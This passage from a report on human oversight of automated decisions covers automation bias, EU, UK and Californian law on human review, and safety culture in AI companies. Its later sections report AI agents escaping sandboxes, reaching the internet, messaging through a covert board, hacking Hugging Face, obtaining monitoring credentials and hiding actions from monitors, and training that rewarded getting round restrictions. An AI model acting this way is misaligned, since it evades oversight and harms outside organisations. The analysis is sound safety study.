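The subpostmasters fit the concept better. They had no control over Horizon's code and could not inspect its fault records, but they had to pay for the false shortfalls it reported, and some went to prison. Blaming them also protected Horizon, because each conviction seemed to confirm that its figures were right.

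### Whether automation was really the problem

These failures could be seen as bad policy or dishonesty in which automation played only a minor part, and a lot of evidence supports this view. Australia's Cabinet received a misleading proposal, and the Post Office maintained that its system was accurate when its staff at least should have known it was not. According to the broadcaster EO, the Dutch parliamentary inquiry held parliament jointly responsible for passing bad laws. Training reviewers to resist automation bias would not have made an unlawful debt lawful or forced a prosecutor to disclose a bug.

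One way to judge the role of automation is to ask what would have happened if people had done the same work without it. The argument that automation was not the main cause of harm is strongest in the Dutch case. The all-or-nothing rule would have ruined any parent caught by it, however officials had selected them, and many parents came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies rather than through a risk score. The model affected which parents were harmed, but the law and its enforcement explain most of the severity.

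Income averaging was also wrong when Australian officials did it by hand, but they could not have done it on the same scale. If a manual review took two hours, 20,000 reviews a week would have needed more than 1,000 full-time staff, some of whom would have asked for payslips, as officials had done before. Automation made a bad policy cheap enough to apply to hundreds of thousands of people and removed the staff who might have corrected individual debts.

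The Post Office's dishonest assurances about Horizon did so much harm because judges, juries and sometimes the defendants' own lawyers, mostly acting in good faith, found it easier to believe that a subpostmaster had stolen than that a computer had miscounted. Williams, in *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, refers to the harm that came from "misplaced reliance" on the system.

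The Uber crash involved over-reliance most directly, both by the operator and by managers who assumed that one person would keep watching.

It can also be hard to separate dishonesty from a failure to take warnings seriously. An official investigation found that 12 people involved in Robodebt had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Yet Wong (2024), in *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music*, reports that the investigators described officials with "impeccable professional reputations" who had become blinded to the risks. Like the nurse at the dispensing cabinet, they discounted evidence against the system, but unlike the nurse they had years to reconsider and stood to lose the scheme's savings, and perhaps their reputations, if the system was wrong. Experiments on automation bias rarely give participants such a stake, so they probably understate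 how stubbornly an organisation will defend a faulty system.

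## What the law requires of human review

Lawmakers in Europe and California have responded to faulty automated decisions partly by requiring organisations to involve a person. Their rules mostly concern decisions with serious effects, such as refusing a loan or dismissing a worker. The rules specify in some detail who should review these decisions but seldom require evidence that the reviewers catch errors.

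### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are online recruitment without human intervention and automatic refusals of online credit applications.

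An organisation can fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. It must also provide safeguards that, at a minimum, let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

A human reviewer can take part before a decision is made, which can move the decision outside Article 22, or reconsider the decision after a machine has made it.

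Involvement before the decision has to be meaningful, although Article 22 doesn't use that word. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying a system's output without influencing the result doesn't count. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, when it found that employees' part in Uber's dismissal of drivers was little more than symbolic and ruled that the dismissals were therefore automated decisions.

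Article 22's rights to human intervention and to contest the decision apply only to fully automated decisions, so an applicant whose file received a brief but genuine review can have fewer rights than one whose file nobody read.

### The SCHUFA judgment

An organisation might also try to avoid Article 22 by buying a score from another company and having its own staff make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited this option in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that lenders made the decisions.

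The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the score played "a determining role" in whether someone got credit. A German court had found that banks almost always refused applicants with low scores. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe them one and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

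The CJEU also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The judgment still allows credit scoring, but an agency whose scores largely determine lending decisions must qualify for one of Article 22's three exceptions.

Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders drew on the score. A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores is imperfect evidence of that influence. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 such applicants. If its staff would have refused 95 of them without seeing the score, the score changed very little. If they would have refused only 60, it changed the outcome for 37 people. The bank could test this by having staff judge a random sample of files without the score, but an applicant cannot.

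The court returned to trade secrecy in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

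Article 22 may change. In November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision, which would make it easier for lenders to decide without human involvement. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from May 2026, shows that governments were then still negotiating the data-protection half of the package. The original wording applies unless the governments and the European Parliament agree on a new one.

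### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also applies when a person makes the final decision. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

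- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems to pose a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

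A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to find someone in a crowd. A deployer may act on a match only after at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply to some of the most serious uses.

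A second reviewer helps most if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%. But they see the same photographs, and some pairs of faces are harder to tell apart than others. If each reviewer confirms 10% of the easy false matches and 50% of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of both, they will jointly confirm 13%. The figure could approach 30% if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and defers to it, which is why separate confirmation matters. Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more true matches. Two reviewers who each recognise 90% of true matches would jointly confirm only 81% if their mistakes were independent.

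None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The AI Omnibus, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). These dates are fixed, even if the technical standards meant to help companies comply arrive late. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, still shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

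Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must eventually comply either way. A company could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying.

The Omnibus also weakened a training duty that already covers all providers and deployers. They previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*, they now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

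### Whether awareness of automation bias is enforceable

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) found little in the Act's legislative history to explain why lawmakers singled it out. They believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the Act places the duty on providers, when it should fall on deployers instead or as well. Providers must enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, but they control only the system's design, interface and instructions. Deployers control workload, training and accountability, which also affect how carefully people check. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention automation bias, although Laux and Ruschemeier argue that its requirements for competence,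 training and support should cover it.

A provider could also try to meet the duty just by adding a warning to the manual. Experiments on warnings have had mixed results, which suggests that this would not be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act requires oversight to be effective, so measures that do not work should not satisfy it. This reading is reasonable, but no court has yet tested it.

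Proving a violation would be hard, because a single wrong decision is rarely enough to establish automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine reviewers' instructions or use time stamps to see how long reviewers spent on each case.

Courts may also disagree about which decisions were wrong. Suppose a provider promises that its hiring system will select people from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. The system selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised 80%. The employer may still consider the selection fair, since one more woman would have closed the gap and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed percentage. Without agreement on whether the selection was fair, nobody can establish whether the reviewer who accepted it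 relied too much on the system.

The focus on automation bias could also lead reviewers to reject good advice, because a provider that fears a fine might design its interface to emphasise doubt. Lawmakers may have considered this risk acceptable to keep people in control, but the people affected by needless overrides also bear the consequences.

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and a provider can decide for itself that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for instance because it is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system whatever its provider intended. The exemption is limited, because systems in the listed areas that profile individuals always count as high-risk. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) also reports that the Commission's draft guidance takes into account a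 system's actual influence on employment decisions, so having a human formally decide does not necessarily exempt it.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. This would let the requirements change as the evidence does. But research on some remedies is so inconsistent that a company could probably find a study to support whatever it already does. They acknowledge that testing each oversight arrangement directly would provide better evidence, but they expect lawmakers to consider it too expensive to require for every high-risk system.

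They also warn that a company can comply with the AI Act and still break Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank could train its reviewers and tell them about automation bias, but if a credit score determined nearly every loan decision, the score would count as an automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment.

### British and Californian rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed Article 22, while California has written a narrower law for the workplace.

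| Law | Decisions covered | When a person must be involved |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision, unless one of three exceptions applies; otherwise on request afterwards |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same | On request afterwards; before the decision mainly if it uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity |
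| California: SB 947 (2026) | Disciplining or dismissing employees | Before every decision |

British law allows most solely automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, which could give organisations more certainty but could also set a low standard.

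The governor of California signed SB 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It is narrower than a bill he vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer cannot use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must give the employee written notice, and the employee can request a description of their own data that the system used.

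The corroboration requirement goes further than a general demand for oversight because the reviewer must look for supporting evidence. But the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse dismisses a worker for low productivity after a broken scanner failed to record some of their work. A reviewer who checks the score against the scanner's records will find that they match, and may count the same faulty evidence twice. The reviewer would learn more by asking the worker or their supervisor, but the law makes this optional.

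The law partly solves the problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier identified. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in such a decision, the employer, which holds the records, must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the law does not define "primarily relies", so employers can still dispute when corroboration is necessary.

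The penalty is $500 per violation. If that were the only consequence, a $100 review would save an employer money only if the chance of being penalised for skipping it exceeded 1 in 5. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal costs, which strengthens the incentive. But enforcement depends on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, because legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show this change.

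### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies rest on a mistaken view of what people can do. He examined 41 policies and found three main approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to override a system, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

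Green objects to all three kinds of rule. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid by adding a person who does little. Giving people discretion to override a system helps only if they override the right outputs, and experiments suggest that they often override the wrong ones. Requiring meaningful involvement usually means giving reviewers training or explanations, which don't reliably help them recognise the system's mistakes.

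He concludes that oversight rules can do more harm than having no rule. An agency may promise that an official will check every output, and so get approval for a faulty system it could not otherwise defend. If the official then misses an error, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the official, which makes them harder to hold responsible.

Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the case. Without that evidence, the agency could not use the promise of oversight to justify the system.

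Some people can oversee algorithms effectively. About a tenth of the bail judges in one American city improved on an algorithm when they overrode it, and West Point cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they received. Green's proposal is consistent with this evidence, since it requires only that an agency find out whether its own reviewers can oversee the algorithm. The variation between reviewers is a good reason to check.

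Such a test need not be very expensive. Before the system affected anyone, the agency could plant errors in past cases and measure how many its reviewers caught.

The more serious objection is that delay can also do harm. Suppose officials working alone make 10,000 decisions a year and get 20% wrong, while a new system with weak oversight would get 10% wrong. A year spent gathering evidence would mean 1,000 more wrong decisions. This is a reason to run a trial quickly, but the agency still needs one, because it cannot know that the new arrangement is better until it has compared the two. If the new arrangement is better even without effective oversight, the agency should defend it on that basis and not pretend that reviewers will catch its errors.

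### What human review provides besides accuracy

Defenders of human review can accept much of Green's evidence and still want a person involved. A hearing lets people explain circumstances that the system did not consider. A reviewer can take responsibility for the result and give them reasons they can understand and dispute. Someone who loses their job or their benefits may be owed these things even if a machine would have reached the same decision.

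The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that people who judge others in a democracy should themselves be liable to judgement, which a machine cannot be. In his research on courts and policing, the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily if they think the procedure was fair and gave them a chance to speak.

Tyler's finding also supports Green's worry, because a polite hearing could make people accept a decision they should challenge. A hearing has value beyond reassurance only if the reviewer listens, has the power to change the decision and can explain the real reasons for it. A person can fairly take responsibility only for something they had the time and authority to get right.

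These purposes don't require someone to approve every output. Reviewing 10,000 decisions for ten minutes each takes about 1,667 hours. If 300 people contest their decisions and each gets an hour with an official, the hearings take 300 hours, and each person gets six times as long. This risks helping only the people who complain, as happened under Robodebt.

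## Safety culture in the companies that build AI

The law can give someone the authority to stop an AI system, but that person still has to recognise a warning and act on it. The companies that build AI rely on their own staff to do this when training and testing new models. Whether a warning leads to action depends partly on a company's safety culture, meaning the shared habits, priorities and incentives that determine how it treats risk and warnings.

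### How damage to the O-rings became normal

Much of the thinking on this subject comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book about the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986 the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped.

The joint's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings at all. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they analysed it, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety and accepted the damage as a known risk. More boosters came back with damaged seals, and each safe flight seemed to confirm the earlier decision. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from safety rules because nothing has yet gone wrong. She argued that managers followed the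 procedures for assessing risk and sincerely believed that the launch was safe, and she rejected the idea that they had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives.

On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued for a delay because the forecast was below freezing. NASA officials disputed their case, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. The engineers had been required to show that the launch was unsafe, which reversed the usual burden of proof.

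Better use of the flight records would have helped show that cold weather made launching Challenger riskier. Among the flights with O-ring damage, some had launched in warm weather and some in cold, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also looked at the undamaged flights. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

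The 24 earlier flights without a disaster were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If the true risk had been 1 in 25 per flight, 24 safe flights in a row would still have happened more than a third of the time.

### What culture can achieve

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, doubted that a good culture could prevent every disaster. His normal accident theory, published in 1984, concerns systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that such systems will eventually have a serious accident even if everyone does their job well. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a valve stuck open and contradictory readings misled the operators.

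Researchers on high-reliability organisations studied places such as aircraft carriers, which run hazardous operations with few accidents. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that these organisations tend to treat small irregularities as possible signs of a larger problem, value maintenance as well as innovation, and make clear who is accountable for each decision. After a failure, the organisations tend to try to improve the system instead of looking for someone to blame.

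The two schools disagree about whether extra safeguards help. High-reliability researchers favour overlapping checks, so people can catch each other's mistakes. Perrow thought each added safeguard was another part that could fail or interact badly with the rest. Kroll and colleagues side with the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that a safeguard can help if its designers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still.

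Perrow and the high-reliability researchers also disagreed about authority. Perrow argued that complex systems need local staff who can improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control, and that an organisation can't do both well. High-reliability researchers replied that aircraft carriers do. The ships have a strict hierarchy, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt flight operations.

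Past accidents can't easily settle the argument, because one accident can fit several theories. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) interpret Three Mile Island as a case of normalisation of deviance as well as complexity, because its operators had got used to handling anomalies informally without reporting them.

### Four mechanisms in AI companies

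Barkett and colleagues argue that the same four mechanisms weakened safety before past disasters and now operate in AI companies.

| Mechanism | Historical example | Claim about AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA had already postponed the launch several times | Competition makes safety work look like a source of delay |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | Companies treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
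| Structural secrecy | Reports of anomalies did not reach people who could act on them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on releases |
| Weakened independent oversight | Boeing's own employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. It fitted larger engines to an existing aircraft and added software called MCAS to compensate for the change in handling. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. On one flight in 2018 and another in 2019, it received faulty readings and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

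The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis it was supposed to oversee. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns about certification. Past success gave false assurance here too. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing cited the system's good record in a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways.

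Like Boeing, AI companies test their own products, but they have never faced a regulator as strong as the FAA. Their oversight is weak more because nobody has built it yet than because it has declined. The idea of deviance is also hard to apply to them, because it requires a rule to depart from. NASA's engineers knew that the O-rings were not supposed to erode, whereas AI companies are still writing many of their safety standards. An outsider may be unable to tell whether a company's standards have slipped or were always low.

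Barkett and colleagues rely mainly on published policies, earlier research and statements by staff who resigned. They accept that this evidence is consistent with normalisation but does not prove it. Others had applied the idea to AI before their paper. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who warned that companies were letting language models take consequential actions with less and less human oversight because "it worked last time".

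Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from past disasters. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, are always in a rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and blame operators for failures. Their example of discouraging bad news is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk staff found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank and responded by changing the assumptions in their model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after interest rates rose.

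They also warn against treating culture as something a company can install. Appointing an official critic achieves little if nobody has to act on the criticism. A stronger arrangement is to decide in advance how the company will respond to a warning. Companies that run large websites already do this with "error budgets". A service with a target of 99.9% availability can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up that time, engineers can delay new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can still override the rule, but they have to do so openly.

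### Missed warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they had got around both restrictions and were exchanging messages through a shared internal service.

The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and, for the June alert, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

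| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board; they decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team opened an incident and later rebuilt the service; evaluations then resumed |
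| 11 July | Agents began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the intrusion |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to respond adequately after the first observation. The leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although colleagues had seen it in May. They repaired the service, which also wiped the board, but the agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

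This is strong evidence of structural secrecy, because different groups knew different parts of what had happened, but it is weaker evidence of normalisation. The staff who let the evaluation continue in June may have grown used to agents breaking rules, or they may have misjudged an unfamiliar event. To tell which, an investigator would need to know how they had responded to earlier alerts.

OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not happen in June.

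The company also had a clue about which tests were likely to cause trouble. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. Agents were apparently looking for other ways to succeed at tasks they could not complete.

Since the incident, OpenAI has set clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof back on those who want to continue, the reverse of what happened before the *Challenger* launch.

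Such a rule can also correct for outsiders bearing much of the harm. Suppose a pause costs $20,000 and failing to stop a real break-in costs $2 million. Pausing is worthwhile if more than 1 alert in 100 is real. If the company bears only a tenth of the damage, pausing is in its own interest only when more than 1 alert in 10 is real.

OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their investigation therefore did not cover the earlier missed warnings. The public account of what staff knew in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI, though it worked with the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings.

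Some of the evidence supports Kroll and colleagues' emphasis on the whole system. In later tests, OpenAI found that a model could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Axios's report that the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool also gives some support to Perrow's concern about added safeguards.

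However, Kroll and colleagues seem to go too far here in rejecting the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, which may have made the break-in more likely. The company's training choices shaped the model's behaviour, so a full explanation has to include both the organisation and the model.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

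Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic began searching records of its own security evaluations for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of a total of three organisations.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. Neither company knew. The earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

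Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The company responded quickly once the review was under way, but in a letter to its chief executive, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) objected that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also complained that Anthropic had not properly answered his question about whether anyone had warned it of the risk.

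In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence and had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests. Sampling is a poor way to find such rare events. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have missed all of them more than half the time.

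The company's account of its training also provides evidence of production pressure. By spring 2026 the company was creating training environments faster than it could vet them. In some cases, automated monitors correctly flagged an environment as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the warning as a false alarm. This under-reliance on the monitors left flawed environments in use for too long.

Anthropic suspects that these flaws contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while the same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

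The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a longer fault, in which one of Anthropic's safeguards did not run on contractors' conversations for about eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the fault in August, in the same report that raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". A safeguard that isn't running raises no alerts, which can look like a sign that nothing is wrong.

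### Pauses, pledges and a cancelled release

The evidence from the companies' policies and decisions in 2026 is mixed. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*) and Transformer (*The end of voluntary pauses*) reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This closely fits Barkett and colleagues' account, because the new condition concerns competition rather than the danger of the model.

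Yet in the same month Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs that it had learned to cheat. In April it stopped all changes to its main training environments for roughly a month and flagged more than 10% of them for repair. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Anthropic made these decisions before the public incidents of July, so embarrassment over those cannot explain them. They are good evidence that people sometimes treated anomalies as warnings, although the work overlooked evaluations run by outside companies.

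After the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller-scale work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused great cost and delay to its research. Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

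In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Shelving a release because of internal tests is stronger evidence of caution than repairing a system after a break-in, though OpenAI was by then under intense public scrutiny.

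A pause after a public failure is only weak evidence of a changed culture. After *Challenger*, NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years and redesigned the booster joint that had failed. It lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, after it had come to accept foam breaking off the fuel tank during launches. The official investigation found that NASA had again normalised a known fault.

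Outside reviewers have also found continuing weaknesses at OpenAI. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. It is encouraging that they could publish these findings, though they still depended on OpenAI for access.

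Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing learning from normalisation by checking whether companies revise their safety policies in response to new evidence or to competition. Anthropic's February change looks like normalisation by this test. OpenAI began rewriting its main safety policy as its models approached the most serious danger thresholds in the old version, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The promise of stronger monitoring suggests learning, but a company could also rewrite a threshold to avoid having to stop at it. Only the final text and how OpenAI applies it will show which happened.

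### What would test the theory

Most of this theory comes from studying disasters, which makes it easy to mistake common behaviour for a cause. Suppose 80 of 100 organisations tolerate departures from their safety rules and 20 do not, and 5% of each group has a disaster. Investigators will find tolerated departures in four of the five disasters, even though tolerating them made no difference to the risk. People made a similar mistake before the *Challenger* launch, when they compared the damaged flights with one another and left out the undamaged ones.

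Barkett and colleagues accept part of this objection. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how normalisation works but not how often it ends in failure. Kroll and colleagues similarly note that an accident proves a system unsafe, but a system that has had no accidents may still be unsafe.

Better tests would use records that companies collect before anyone knows how events will turn out.

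| Data | What normalisation would predict | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to repeated anomalies | Staff respond less each time, although nobody has shown that the anomaly is harmless | Staff must classify anomalies consistently |
| Near misses | Staff report a falling share of them | A rise in reports can mean more danger or more openness |
| Repeated anonymous staff surveys | Fewer people believe they could stop a run | Those who lost confidence may have left |
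| Formal objections | Objections rarely delay a release, even when they later prove right | Researchers must also count the objections that proved wrong |

The first row would be the most direct test, because it follows the process that Vaughan described. A company might stop 60% of runs after a certain kind of alert in January and only 20% in June. The drop is sensible if the company has learned in the meantime that most such alerts are false, but it looks like normalisation if the only new evidence is that nothing bad has happened.

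Counts of reported near misses can rise much faster than the near misses themselves. Suppose an automated search of one quarter's records finds 40 cases in which agents broke the rules, 10 of which staff had reported at the time. In the next quarter it finds 60, of which staff had reported 45. Reports have more than quadrupled although cases have grown by only half, because staff reported 75% of them rather than 25%. Anonymous, no-fault reporting of the kind used in aviation could encourage staff to come forward, but researchers would still need the automated search to find the cases that staff didn't report.

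Comparing the leading AI companies can't establish much because there are so few of them, but each has many teams and alerts. A company could randomly vary whether an alert goes only to the team running a test or also to an independent group, then send harmless practice alerts and measure how quickly people respond. It could also survey staff who leave, since public statements by former employees come disproportionately from those with serious complaints.

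Little of this information is public. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, but that figure means little without the number of runs OpenAI searched and the number of cases its staff had already noticed. Casar asked Anthropic how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, and he says the company did not answer.
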